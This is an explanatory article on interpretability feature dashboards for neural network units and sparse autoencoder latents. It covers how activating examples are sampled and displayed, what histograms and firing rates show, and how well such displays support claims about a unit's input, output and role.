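# Feature Dashboards and Activating Examples as Explanations of Neural Network Units

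## What a feature dashboard is and what it claims

A feature dashboard is a page that describes one small part of a neural network by showing how that part behaves. It includes the texts or images that the part responds to most strongly, a few statistics, and a list of the outputs that the part makes more likely. It doesn't have to explain what the part is for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, often start with such a page when they study an unfamiliar part. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts these pages, lets users search about 50 million such parts.

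### Units, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from the list before it, and a neuron is one position in such a list. To get a neuron's value, the network multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and, in many designs, replaces a negative result with zero. That value is the neuron's activation on the input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each of its neurons has one activation per token. An image model applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which has one activation per image patch. "Unit" is the general word for any such quantity that a researcher can inspect.

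Nothing in the network records what a unit responds to. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs and never assigns a neuron to a subject. In an image model, the weights are readable only in the first layer, where they apply directly to pixels and a researcher can print them as a picture, often of an edge or a stroke. A neuron in a higher layer has weights on other neurons, whose roles are just as unclear. Researchers therefore run many inputs through the network, keep those that excite the unit, and look for what they share. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) gave the rationale that the pattern a unit responds to most could be a good first approximation to what the unit does.

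The method is hard to apply when the inputs have nothing obvious in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. They disagree about how many neurons are polysemantic, but cases like these persuaded many of them that the neuron was the wrong thing to study.

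One proposed cause is superposition. A network may benefit from representing many more concepts than it has neurons. If each concept is rare, the network can represent each one with its own weighted combination of neurons and tolerate the overlap, because few concepts occur at once. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron with several meanings can lower the loss even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for only one kind, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with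 two meanings.

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, the combination is the better unit. A direction is such a weighted combination. Projecting the layer's state onto it yields one number per token, which serves as an activation just as a neuron's value does. There are endlessly many directions, though, and a researcher needs some way to pick out the useful ones. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few of them:

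x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of neuron activations on one token, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is active. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the strengths fᵢ. The second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 directions. Recovering 4,096 strengths from 512 activations is tractable only because nearly all of the strengths are zero on any given token.

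An entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, which is where the dashboard gets its name. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that this is different from recovering a particular meaningful structure. The autoencoder replaces 512 unlabelled neurons with 4,096 unlabelled latents, and researchers hope that each latent will be easier to recognise than a neuron.

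### The panels

The largest panel on the page for latent 3450 in that dictionary holds the activating examples, which are short extracts of text with shading that marks the latent's activation on each token. Here the shading falls mostly on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, languages that share the Arabic script. The way a page selects its examples affects what a reader sees in them. Some dashboards show only the strongest examples, while the 2023 design adds groups from lower levels of activation.

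An activation histogram shows how often the latent activates at each strength. The horizontal axis gives the activation and the vertical axis gives the number of sampled tokens, usually leaving out the zeros because there are so many that the other bars would be hard to see. The firing rate, which many dashboards label activation density, is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in this model's training data, so a latent that fired on all Arabic script and nothing else would have a firing rate of about that much.

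Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. The logit-effect table lists the tokens whose scores the latent's direction raises most and those it lowers most. The simplest way to compute these effects is to multiply the direction by the weights that lead to the vocabulary, which requires no text. Latent 3450 promotes Arabic characters and the byte fragments from which the model assembles them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Neuronpedia page with a second histogram, which plots these effects over the vocabulary.

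Another panel lists related neurons, those whose activations correlate most closely with the latent's. Readers can use it to check whether the latent simply duplicates an existing neuron. The closest neuron to latent 3450 responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found only one such example, from one neuron. Anyone inspecting this model neuron by neuron would have missed the latent.

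Dashboards now commonly include a language model's description of what the unit responds to and a text box for testing it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to produce the description, which is to give a language model the activating examples and ask for a common label. The description summarises the examples panel, so it omits whatever the panel omits. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's user guide, a visitor can type any text into the box and see at once how strongly the latent responds to it.

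### Three claims in one label

Someone who has read the page for latent 3450 will probably call it "the Arabic latent". That name can be a claim about the unit's input (Arabic script makes it fire), its output (it makes the model write Arabic script) or its role (the model relies on it when processing Arabic). A page can support one of these claims while leaving the others open.

The examples, the histogram and the firing rate are all evidence about the input claim, but they support some parts of it better than others. The unit fired on every extract in the examples panel, so the panel is good evidence about specificity, the share of a unit's activations on which the proposed concept is present. It is poor evidence about sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit activates, because it leaves out the occurrences on which the unit doesn't fire. For example, Bricken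 and colleagues found Arabic passages in which latent 3450 does not fire on the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", and a different latent fires in exactly those places.

For the claim about output, a reader has to turn to the logit-effect table, which often agrees with the examples but need not. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a latent whose examples are about competition in business and finance but which promotes the concept of war in the output. Only the two together suggest that the latent deals with phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a latent that leads the model to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. The table can also change how a reader interprets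 a latent that looks plain from its examples. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose, but also on "special" and "this". The table shows that it promotes words like "denominator", which explains the mix, since all three words can come just before such a noun.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of thousands of units, some from activating examples and some from output tokens, and tested how well each description captured the unit's inputs and its effect on outputs. For the input test, they generated sentences that should and should not activate the unit according to the description, and compared its activations on them. For the output test, they set the unit to a high value while the model wrote text, then asked a judge model to use the description to distinguish that text from text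 written with two other units set high. Descriptions from examples generally did better on the input test and descriptions from output tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two sources gave the best overall results. A dashboard that showed only activating examples would therefore leave out useful information about how the unit affects the model's output.

No standard panel settles the claim about role. Agreement between the examples and the table is some evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, not on what the network does with them. If latent 3450 merely reflected a pattern in the training text, there would be no reason for its direction to promote Arabic characters. Bricken and colleagues also set the latent to zero and found that the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Their dashboards show such effects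 by underlining the examples, which is the closest any panel comes to evidence about role.

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction combines two components. One tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and the other drives the output but is normally dormant. Editing along this direction changes the model's answer through a route that the unedited model does not use. An intervention can also make a unit that the model uses look unimportant, because a backup pathway may compensate for its loss. Unit names make such mistakes more serious. An Anthropic paper in the company's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, reported latents related to deception but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies differs from being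 capable of lying.

### Prediction as the standard

A display explains a unit to the extent that someone who has seen it can predict how the unit responds to new inputs. This is a stricter standard than whether the person feels they understand the unit, a feeling that comes easily from looking at a page of examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied the stricter standard to channels of an image model in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Their participants studied images that excite a channel strongly, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. The task is based on "forward simulation", proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017, in which a person is given an input and an explanation and guesses what the model will compute. Random guessing between two images is right half the time, which gives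 a baseline for judging participants' scores.

The same standard can test the output claim. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model a description of a latent and asked whether the latent would promote a token the model had not yet seen. The model was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

How much a good score means depends on the new inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a description based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They rank successful prediction on unseen positive and negative cases higher, and tests with near misses, which separate the unit from similar ones, higher still. Even accurate prediction doesn't establish the role claim, because a person could forecast every activation of a unit correctly and still not know whether the model uses it.

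### Where the format came from

Characterising a cell by its preferred stimulus is older than deep learning. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a neuron in a cat's visual cortex when the faint moving shadow of a projector slide's edge made it fire, and they went on to describe cells by the orientation of line that excites them. Erhan and colleagues considered describing artificial units by images from a dataset, but saw difficulties in deciding how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image mattered. Instead they started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the unit's activation, while holding the overall size of the input fixed. Zeiler and Fergus returned to real images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) and addressed the last difficulty. For each channel they showed the nine strongest image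 patches beside a projection of the structure in each patch that caused the response. One set of patches seemed to have nothing in common until the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues argued for synthetic images again, on the grounds that optimization separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies it.

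The language-model dashboard took its present form in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published browsable pages for every latent in 90 dictionaries. Callum McDougall reproduced the design in an open library, sae_vis. The *sae-vis announcement post* describes two views, one for a single latent and one that lists the latents most relevant to a user's own text. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* extended that code to produce dashboards at scale. Neuronpedia, which the engineer Johnny Lin created to crowdsource explanations of neurons, began hosting dashboards for SAEs. It added live testing because, as *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* notes, the strongest examples can mislead. The site now covers models including GPT-2 Small, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and hosts probes and custom vectors as well as latents.

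## Collecting the examples

To fill the examples panel, a researcher runs the network on a large body of text or images, records where the unit fires, and picks a few of those places to show. Different choices at each of these steps can produce dashboards that suggest different meanings for the same unit.

### Running the model on a corpus

The usual advice is to use text similar to the training data of the model and the autoencoder, because a latent for some kind of text won't fire if the corpus has none of it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a web corpus, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15 per cent of the latents in a layer never fired, compared with only 1 per cent on the Pile, a mixed corpus closer to the training data. Using passages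 of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, reduced the share from 15 to 5 per cent. An empty dashboard can therefore mean that the researcher used the wrong text or cut it too short.

Collecting examples from a second, different corpus may also help. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues collected examples for the same latents from four corpora. For one latent of the small language model Pythia-160M, another model described bacterial species and infection when given examples from the Pile, and computer viruses when given examples from GitHub code. Using either corpus alone would have hidden the broader idea of infection. Researchers have reported similar shifts for neurons in BERT, an older language model.

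The corpus also has to be large enough for rare units. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires about ten times in 10 million tokens, too few to fill a panel of 20. Latents with full panels therefore tend to be the ones that fire often. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens per corpus. For Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, they had to sample 2,000 latents to find about 250 that were active enough to study, and requiring ten examples per latent would have cut the number from 264 to 130.

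Next, the researcher records the activations. Autoencoder training treats each token's activations as a separate data point and shuffles them, but a dashboard needs the tokens in order. A token means little to a reader without the text around it, as OpenMOSS's *Analyze Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation of a current analysis library, explains. Storage is manageable only because the activations are sparse. A full table for 131,000 latents and 10 million tokens would have about 1.3 trillion entries, but with fewer than 60 latents active per token, fewer than 600 million of them are non-zero.

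A researcher who wants only the strongest examples can keep a running list for each latent, replacing the weakest entry whenever a stronger one appears, without storing the other activations. Sampling from the whole range takes more work because the boundaries between activation bands depend on activations the program has not yet seen. That is probably one reason panels showing only the top examples remain common. *SAEDashboard* processes latents in batches and lets the user choose the corpus and the number of prompts.

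Researchers must decide whether to include the first token of each text, where many models produce unusually large activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports 62 latents in a dictionary for a Llama 3.1 model that fire almost exclusively on that token. Including first tokens fills these latents' panels with unrelated opening words, while excluding them leaves the panels nearly empty.

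### Choosing which activations to show

A latent with a firing rate of 0.1 per cent fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens. A panel of its 20 strongest examples shows 0.2 per cent of its activations, all from the extreme end of the range. (The passages are a larger share if the latent fires on several tokens in a row.)

Suppose the researcher instead sorts the 10,000 activations by strength, cuts the list into four groups of 2,500 and draws five at random from each. The panel still shows 20 examples, or 0.2 per cent of the activations, but 15 of them come from the weaker three quarters. If 40 per cent of the activations in the weakest group had some other trigger, five draws from that group would include at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. That trigger would account for a tenth of the latent's activations, and a panel of the top 20 could leave it out completely. The quantile panel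 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the 20 strongest examples, though.

These bands are quantiles, so each contains the same number of activations. The alternative is to divide the range of strengths into intervals of equal width. The two schemes group activations very differently when weak ones greatly outnumber strong ones. The table assumes 10,000 activations that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a maximum of about 10.

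| Band | Equal-width range | Activations in band | Equal-count range | Activations in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0–2.5 | 9,179 | 0–0.29 | 2,500 |
| Second | 2.5–5 | 753 | 0.29–0.69 | 2,500 |
| Third | 5–7.5 | 62 | 0.69–1.39 | 2,500 |
| Strongest | 7.5–10 | 6 | 1.39–10 | 2,500 |

With five examples per band, the equal-width panel shows five of the six strongest activations and five of the 9,179 weakest. Three quarters of its examples come from 8 per cent of the activations, so a reader can see how the examples change with activation strength but may think strong firing is typical. The equal-count panel is closer to typical behaviour. Three quarters of its examples lie below a seventh of the maximum activation, and there is only about a one in eight chance that any exceeds half the maximum. But if the weak activations are mostly noise, most of the panel will be noise too.

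A simpler scheme draws at random from all the active tokens. On average this gives the same mixture as equal-count quantiles, which differ only in guaranteeing that each band gets its share. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares the schemes by having one language model write a description from 40 examples and another apply it to unseen text in two tests. In the detection test, the second model decides whether each text activates the latent. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. Median detection scores were 0.72 for descriptions from the strongest examples and 0.74 for both random and quantile sampling. Median fuzzing scores were 0.73 for the strongest examples, 0.76 for random sampling and 0.77 for quantile sampling.

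Those differences are small on average but large for some individual latents, in both directions. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, with a detection score of 0.74. Examples from the whole range added cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy to the description, and the score rose to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description scored 0.89. Random examples led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

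The test also favours broad sampling, because it draws its activating texts equally from ten bands of strength. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared similar schemes on GPT-2 and also found that descriptions from the strongest examples did worse. It noted that scores should rise when the examples shown match the examples tested. Someone who cares only about strong activations could reasonably prefer the top examples.

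More examples help up to a point. In the comparison on Gemma, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.73 with 60. Experiments with people also support showing several examples, including weak ones. There are formal rules for choosing a representative set, but standard dashboards don't use them.

### Adding examples that do not activate the unit

Every scheme so far shows only text where the unit fires. Text where it does not fire can show the limits of the pattern it responds to. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Someone who sees only activating examples may conclude that it fires on "stop" in general. Seeing that it does not fire on "the bus stop" would correct them.

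Random texts that don't activate the latent rarely contain the word "stop", so they cannot show whether the latent needs the word before it. Harder contrasts have to resemble the activating examples. One source is text that activates neighbouring latents, those with the most similar directions in the dictionary. EleutherAI tried this, but its method did not properly account for neighbours that fire together with the original latent, so a supposed contrast could also activate that latent. Checking the original latent's activation on every contrast text avoids this error.

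Practice in late 2026 varies. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing bad descriptions, uses 20 examples per latent, five from each of four activation quantiles, and random silent texts for scoring. The examples come from Neuronpedia, so the quantiles are computed over the examples stored there and may not match the latent's full range. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still uses only the contexts with the strongest activations.

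A short list of top examples can cover very little of a unit's activity. The sample display in the OpenMOSS documentation presents the top five examples for a unit that fired 1,207,198 times in about 473 million tokens. The first is about a game that ends when a player takes the last stone, and the others concern search algorithms and code. The documentation describes the unit as detecting "termination condition" patterns. This description may be right, but it is based on about 0.0004 per cent of the unit's activations.

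### Cutting the window and marking the tokens

A panel has room for only a short extract around each active token. A window of 16 tokens is about a dozen English words, which is enough for a latent that responds to a word or phrase. A window of 32 usually holds a sentence, and one of 128 holds a short paragraph. Longer windows can reveal a topic or tone, but they take longer to read and leave room for fewer examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used 32 tokens and found that modest changes in length hardly affected scores. The researchers expected latents that depend on longer stretches of text to score poorly at that length.

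The model may have read 1,024 tokens when the reader sees only 32, so the cause of an activation can lie outside the window. A researcher can look for it by deleting earlier tokens one at a time and recording how far the activation falls. This misses cases in which either of two words would be enough, because deleting one leaves the other. EleutherAI tested whether context matters at all by placing a token that activates a latent among 19 random ones. A substantial share of latents in the early layers of GPT-2 still fired, so any window containing the token is enough to show what activates them.

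Most current language models process text from left to right, so text after the active token cannot have influenced the activation. Ending the window at the active token prevents readers from attributing the activation to a later word. Including text on both sides makes the sentence easier to follow and shows what came next, which is useful when a unit mainly helps predict the next word. The latent that fires on "the" before words like "denominator" is much easier to recognise when the next word is visible. For image models, the equivalent of the window is a crop, and the natural choice is the region of the image that can affect the unit at that position.

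Marking shows which tokens within the window are active. Kim and colleagues make the background more opaque as the activation grows, and the OpenMOSS tool uses three colours for weak, medium and strong activations. A language model that writes descriptions can't see shading, so researchers put the active tokens between double angle brackets and list their activation strengths after the extract. Listing the strengths raised median scores by only about 0.01 in the Gemma tests. For latents that fire on many tokens, EleutherAI optionally marks only tokens whose activation exceeds some fraction of the extract's maximum. This makes the main trigger easier to spot but hides weaker activations. Scaling colours separately for each extract makes a weak example look as intense as a strong one.

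The last step is to remove near-duplicates. Web text and code repeat licences, menus and templates many times, and identical text produces identical activations. If 12 of the top 20 examples are copies of one licence, the reader sees at most nine different texts. One remedy is to allow one example per document and drop any extract that shares most of its tokens with one already chosen. Removing duplicates before sampling keeps the panel full, but it can hide the fact that a latent fires mostly on that licence. Showing one copy with a count of its duplicates would avoid this.

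### How much the choices move automated scores

The July 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues measured how several of these choices affect automated descriptions. A language model wrote each description from ten examples, and the researchers tested it by detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity. In simulation, a model predicts how strongly the latent will fire, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Purity measures whether the strongest activations fall on texts that contain the described concept. The researchers changed the corpus, drew ten examples at random from the 100 strongest five times, and varied the model writing the description, its wording and the design of the autoencoder. The table gives the percentage of the variation they attribute to each source for Pythia-160M.

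| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 | 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Draw of examples | 50 | 20 | 11 | 63 |
| Model writing the description | 5 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Wording | 4 | 8 | 29 | 7 |
| Autoencoder design | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's main text gives 59 per cent, not 50, for the effect of the draw on simulation. With either figure, the corpus and the draw have larger effects than the autoencoder's design, which reaches 15 per cent only for detection on Apertus-8B. The figures compare sources of variation with one another and exclude stable differences between latents.

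The detailed results suggest that the choice of ten examples affects what a description says less than the spread in simulation scores would imply. Mean simulation scores across the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Each mean covers well over 150 latents, so independent random draws should have moved it by only about 0.02. The two models also share nearly the same pattern. Something tied to the draw number seems to have shifted all the latents together, perhaps the texts used for scoring, which Van der Ben and colleagues also suspect. For one latent, all five draws produced nearly the same description of algebraic equations, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

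Mean detection scores varied less, staying between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws on Pythia, though the ranking of individual latents was unstable. Much of that instability may be measurement noise, because each score is based on about 20 texts and a single changed answer moves it by 0.05. The evidence that the corpus matters is stronger, because the descriptions themselves changed, as with the bacteria and the computer viruses. However, the Pile and C4, another general web corpus, also produced different rankings, which is hard to explain by specialised latents.

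Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report which corpus they used, its size and subject matter, how many examples they chose and how, and how many random draws they made. Dashboard readers also need the details about the corpus and examples, because a panel of 20 examples looks much the same whether it shows the 20 strongest activations or a sample from the whole range.

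## Reading the activation histogram and firing rate

The examples panel shows a handful of a latent's activations, whereas the firing rate and activation histogram summarise every activation in the sample. The firing rate is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. Each bar of the histogram counts the tokens whose activations fall within one of a series of equal-width intervals. Together they show how often and how strongly the latent fires, but not what it fires on.

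### How the axes mislead

The histogram leaves out zero activations, so two latents can have histograms of the same shape even if one fires a thousand times as often as the other. The difference appears in the numbers on the vertical axis and in the firing rate printed beside the chart, both of which are easy to overlook.

The scale of the vertical axis matters as much. In the earlier example of equal-width bands, the four intervals held 9,179, 753, 62 and 6 of the 10,000 activations, from weakest to strongest. If the axis is linear and the first bar is 10 centimetres tall, the third is less than a millimetre tall and the fourth is invisible, so the latent seems never to fire strongly. On a logarithmic axis, the bars descend in nearly equal steps and the strong activations are easy to see. But the bar for 62 activations is almost half as tall as the bar for 9,179, so a reader who overlooks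 the scale will think strong firing is common.

The horizontal axis usually ends at the latent's own maximum, so the same position on the chart represents different activations for different latents. The maximum also depends on the sample. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a unit in a Claude model whose displayed examples seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When the researchers wrote their own prompts, a username containing "bombay" activated the unit at 114.9 per cent of the displayed maximum, and a question about "bomb" as slang reached 113.5 per cent. The public dataset used for the display was too narrow. Adding examples to a sample can raise the maximum but not lower it, and when the maximum rises, every bar on a rescaled chart moves to the left.

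### Smooth decay and second peaks

Many histograms fall steadily from left to right because weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. This shape doesn't establish that the latent tracks one concept present to varying degrees, since a latent with one strong trigger and a scatter of unrelated weak ones can produce the same curve. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, lists several possible reasons for weak activations that don't fit a latent's apparent meaning. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or the latent may respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated concepts badly, or overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The researchers may also have slightly misunderstood the latent. The histogram's shape doesn't show which of these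 reasons apply.

A second peak at high activation is more informative. It means that a group of inputs activates the latent to roughly the same strength, as one would expect if the latent detects something that is either present or absent. But duplicated text can also produce a peak, since 500 copies of a software licence give 500 identical activations, and so can a latent that responds to two unrelated things at different typical strengths. Reading examples from each peak shows which of these has happened.

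The histogram sometimes has a gap just above zero, usually because of the autoencoder's design. Some designs set every activation below a learned threshold to zero, which removes the weak activations from the histogram and lowers the firing rate. A latent from such an autoencoder may look cleaner than a similar latent from an older design because its weak activations are missing.

### Latents that almost never fire

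Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires on a large sample. Using 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of latents were dead in a dictionary of 1 million, 35 per cent in one of 4 million and 65 per cent in one of 34 million. These figures depend on the sample size. A latent that fires at random on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, and so of being counted as dead. In a sample of 100 million, that chance is less than 0.01 per cent.

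Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples for their dictionary of 4,096 latents. They found 168 dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million. To study such latents, they plotted a histogram of the firing rates of all the latents in a dictionary. In one dictionary, the rates formed two clusters, around one in 10 million and one in 100,000. They report informally that they could interpret almost every latent in the more active cluster and almost none in the other. They suspect that the less active cluster is an artefact of training the autoencoder, partly because more of its latents died with longer training.

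The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a stranger version of this cluster when he replicated the work. More than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these detected nearly the same direction. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired at once. They would look like separate rare units to a reader who opened a few of their dashboards.

A low firing rate alone is a poor reason to dismiss a latent. Nanda's cut-off of one in 10,000 is ten times the rate at which Bricken and colleagues' interpretable cluster peaks, so a threshold that suits one autoencoder can be badly wrong for another. Large dictionaries should also contain useful latents that fire very rarely. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that a dictionary became more likely than not to have a latent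 for a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a latent for a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens could be useful.

### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Autoencoder training penalises activity, so a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens looks like a failure, especially as its strongest examples often have nothing obvious in common. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such latents are by-products of training. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and worked mainly with autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B. For one layer, they removed the part of the model's activations that lay in the directions its dense latents cover,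 then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the model's own activations.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around zero. If the model represents such a quantity all the time, one latent or the other will be active on a large share of tokens.

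Sun and colleagues sorted the latents they could explain into six classes:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding latents follow whichever idea is current in a particular text.
- Nullspace latents lie in directions with little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of them help to set how confident the model's prediction is.
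- Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a given letter.
- Meaningful-word latents respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than to grammatical words.
- Principal-component latents reconstruct the single direction in which the layer's activations vary most.

A panel of examples can fail to explain context-binding latents. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair or the other while it continued a text, and a judge model decided which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. A standard dashboard takes its examples from many documents, so it would make such a latent look meaningless or suggest a vague label such as "specific named concepts".

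This doesn't make every dense latent meaningful. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points cover the same dense directions as a group but divide them up differently. The dashboard for one dense latent may therefore show an arbitrary part of something that several latents represent together. Anthropic found plausible readings for six of the ten densest units in a dictionary of 30 million, mostly related to grammar or how text breaks into tokens, such as a unit for commas. It didn't find opposite pairs, but it used a different type of dictionary, which models the computation between layers rather than the state of one layer.

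A small number of dense latents account for a large share of activations. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 60 active on an average token, and 100 of its latents each fire on 20 per cent of tokens. Those 100 account for 20 of the 60 activations, or a third, yet a random sample of 100 latents would probably contain one of them or none. For this reason, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind object to the usual practice of averaging interpretability scores over randomly chosen latents, and they explored weighting each latent's score by its firing rate.

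### Colouring the bars

A histogram gives evidence about a latent's meaning when a researcher divides each bar by whether a proposed concept is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) colours the bars by token. For one latent, most of the activations fall on apostrophes, and the proportion is highest in the bars for the strongest activations. Colouring by token works only for latents that respond to a handful of tokens. On a logarithmic count axis, the size of a coloured segment doesn't correspond to its share of the activations, so the histogram needs a linear axis or a separate chart of percentages.

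Colouring measures specificity, the share of activations on which the concept is present. It can't measure sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Occurrences the latent misses have an activation of zero, and the chart leaves out zeros. The apostrophe latent, for example, doesn't fire on every apostrophe.

The table shows how a latent fires on a sample of 10 million tokens. It fires on 10,000 of them, 8,000 of which carry the concept. The concept occurs on 50,000 tokens in the sample.

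| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Latent silent | 42,000 | 9,948,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Specificity is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80 per cent. Sensitivity is 8,000 out of 50,000, or 16 per cent. (Statisticians call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, which here would be 99.98 per cent and would make almost any rarely active latent look excellent.)

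The 20 strongest examples could all carry the concept even if only 1,000 of the latent's 10,000 activations did, or if the latent missed many of the concept's occurrences, so the panel doesn't measure specificity or sensitivity. A researcher can estimate specificity by labelling activations drawn at random, and 100 labels would usually give an estimate within about 8 percentage points of the true value. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because only about one silent token in 240 is a missed occurrence, so the researcher needs a way to find the concept without using the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses language models to write new texts similar to a latent's activating examples.

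### The Arabic-script latent

For latent 3450, the Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues found the concept with a formula. They call it a proxy, and it scores a string of text s by a log-likelihood ratio:

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string in the training data as a whole, which they estimate by multiplying its token frequencies. P(s | context) is its probability in the proposed context, here Arabic script. A positive score means the string is more likely in that context than in general. Earlier text can affect a latent's activation on a token, so they score several strings ending at the token and keep the highest score.

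For scripts they obtain the numerator from Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

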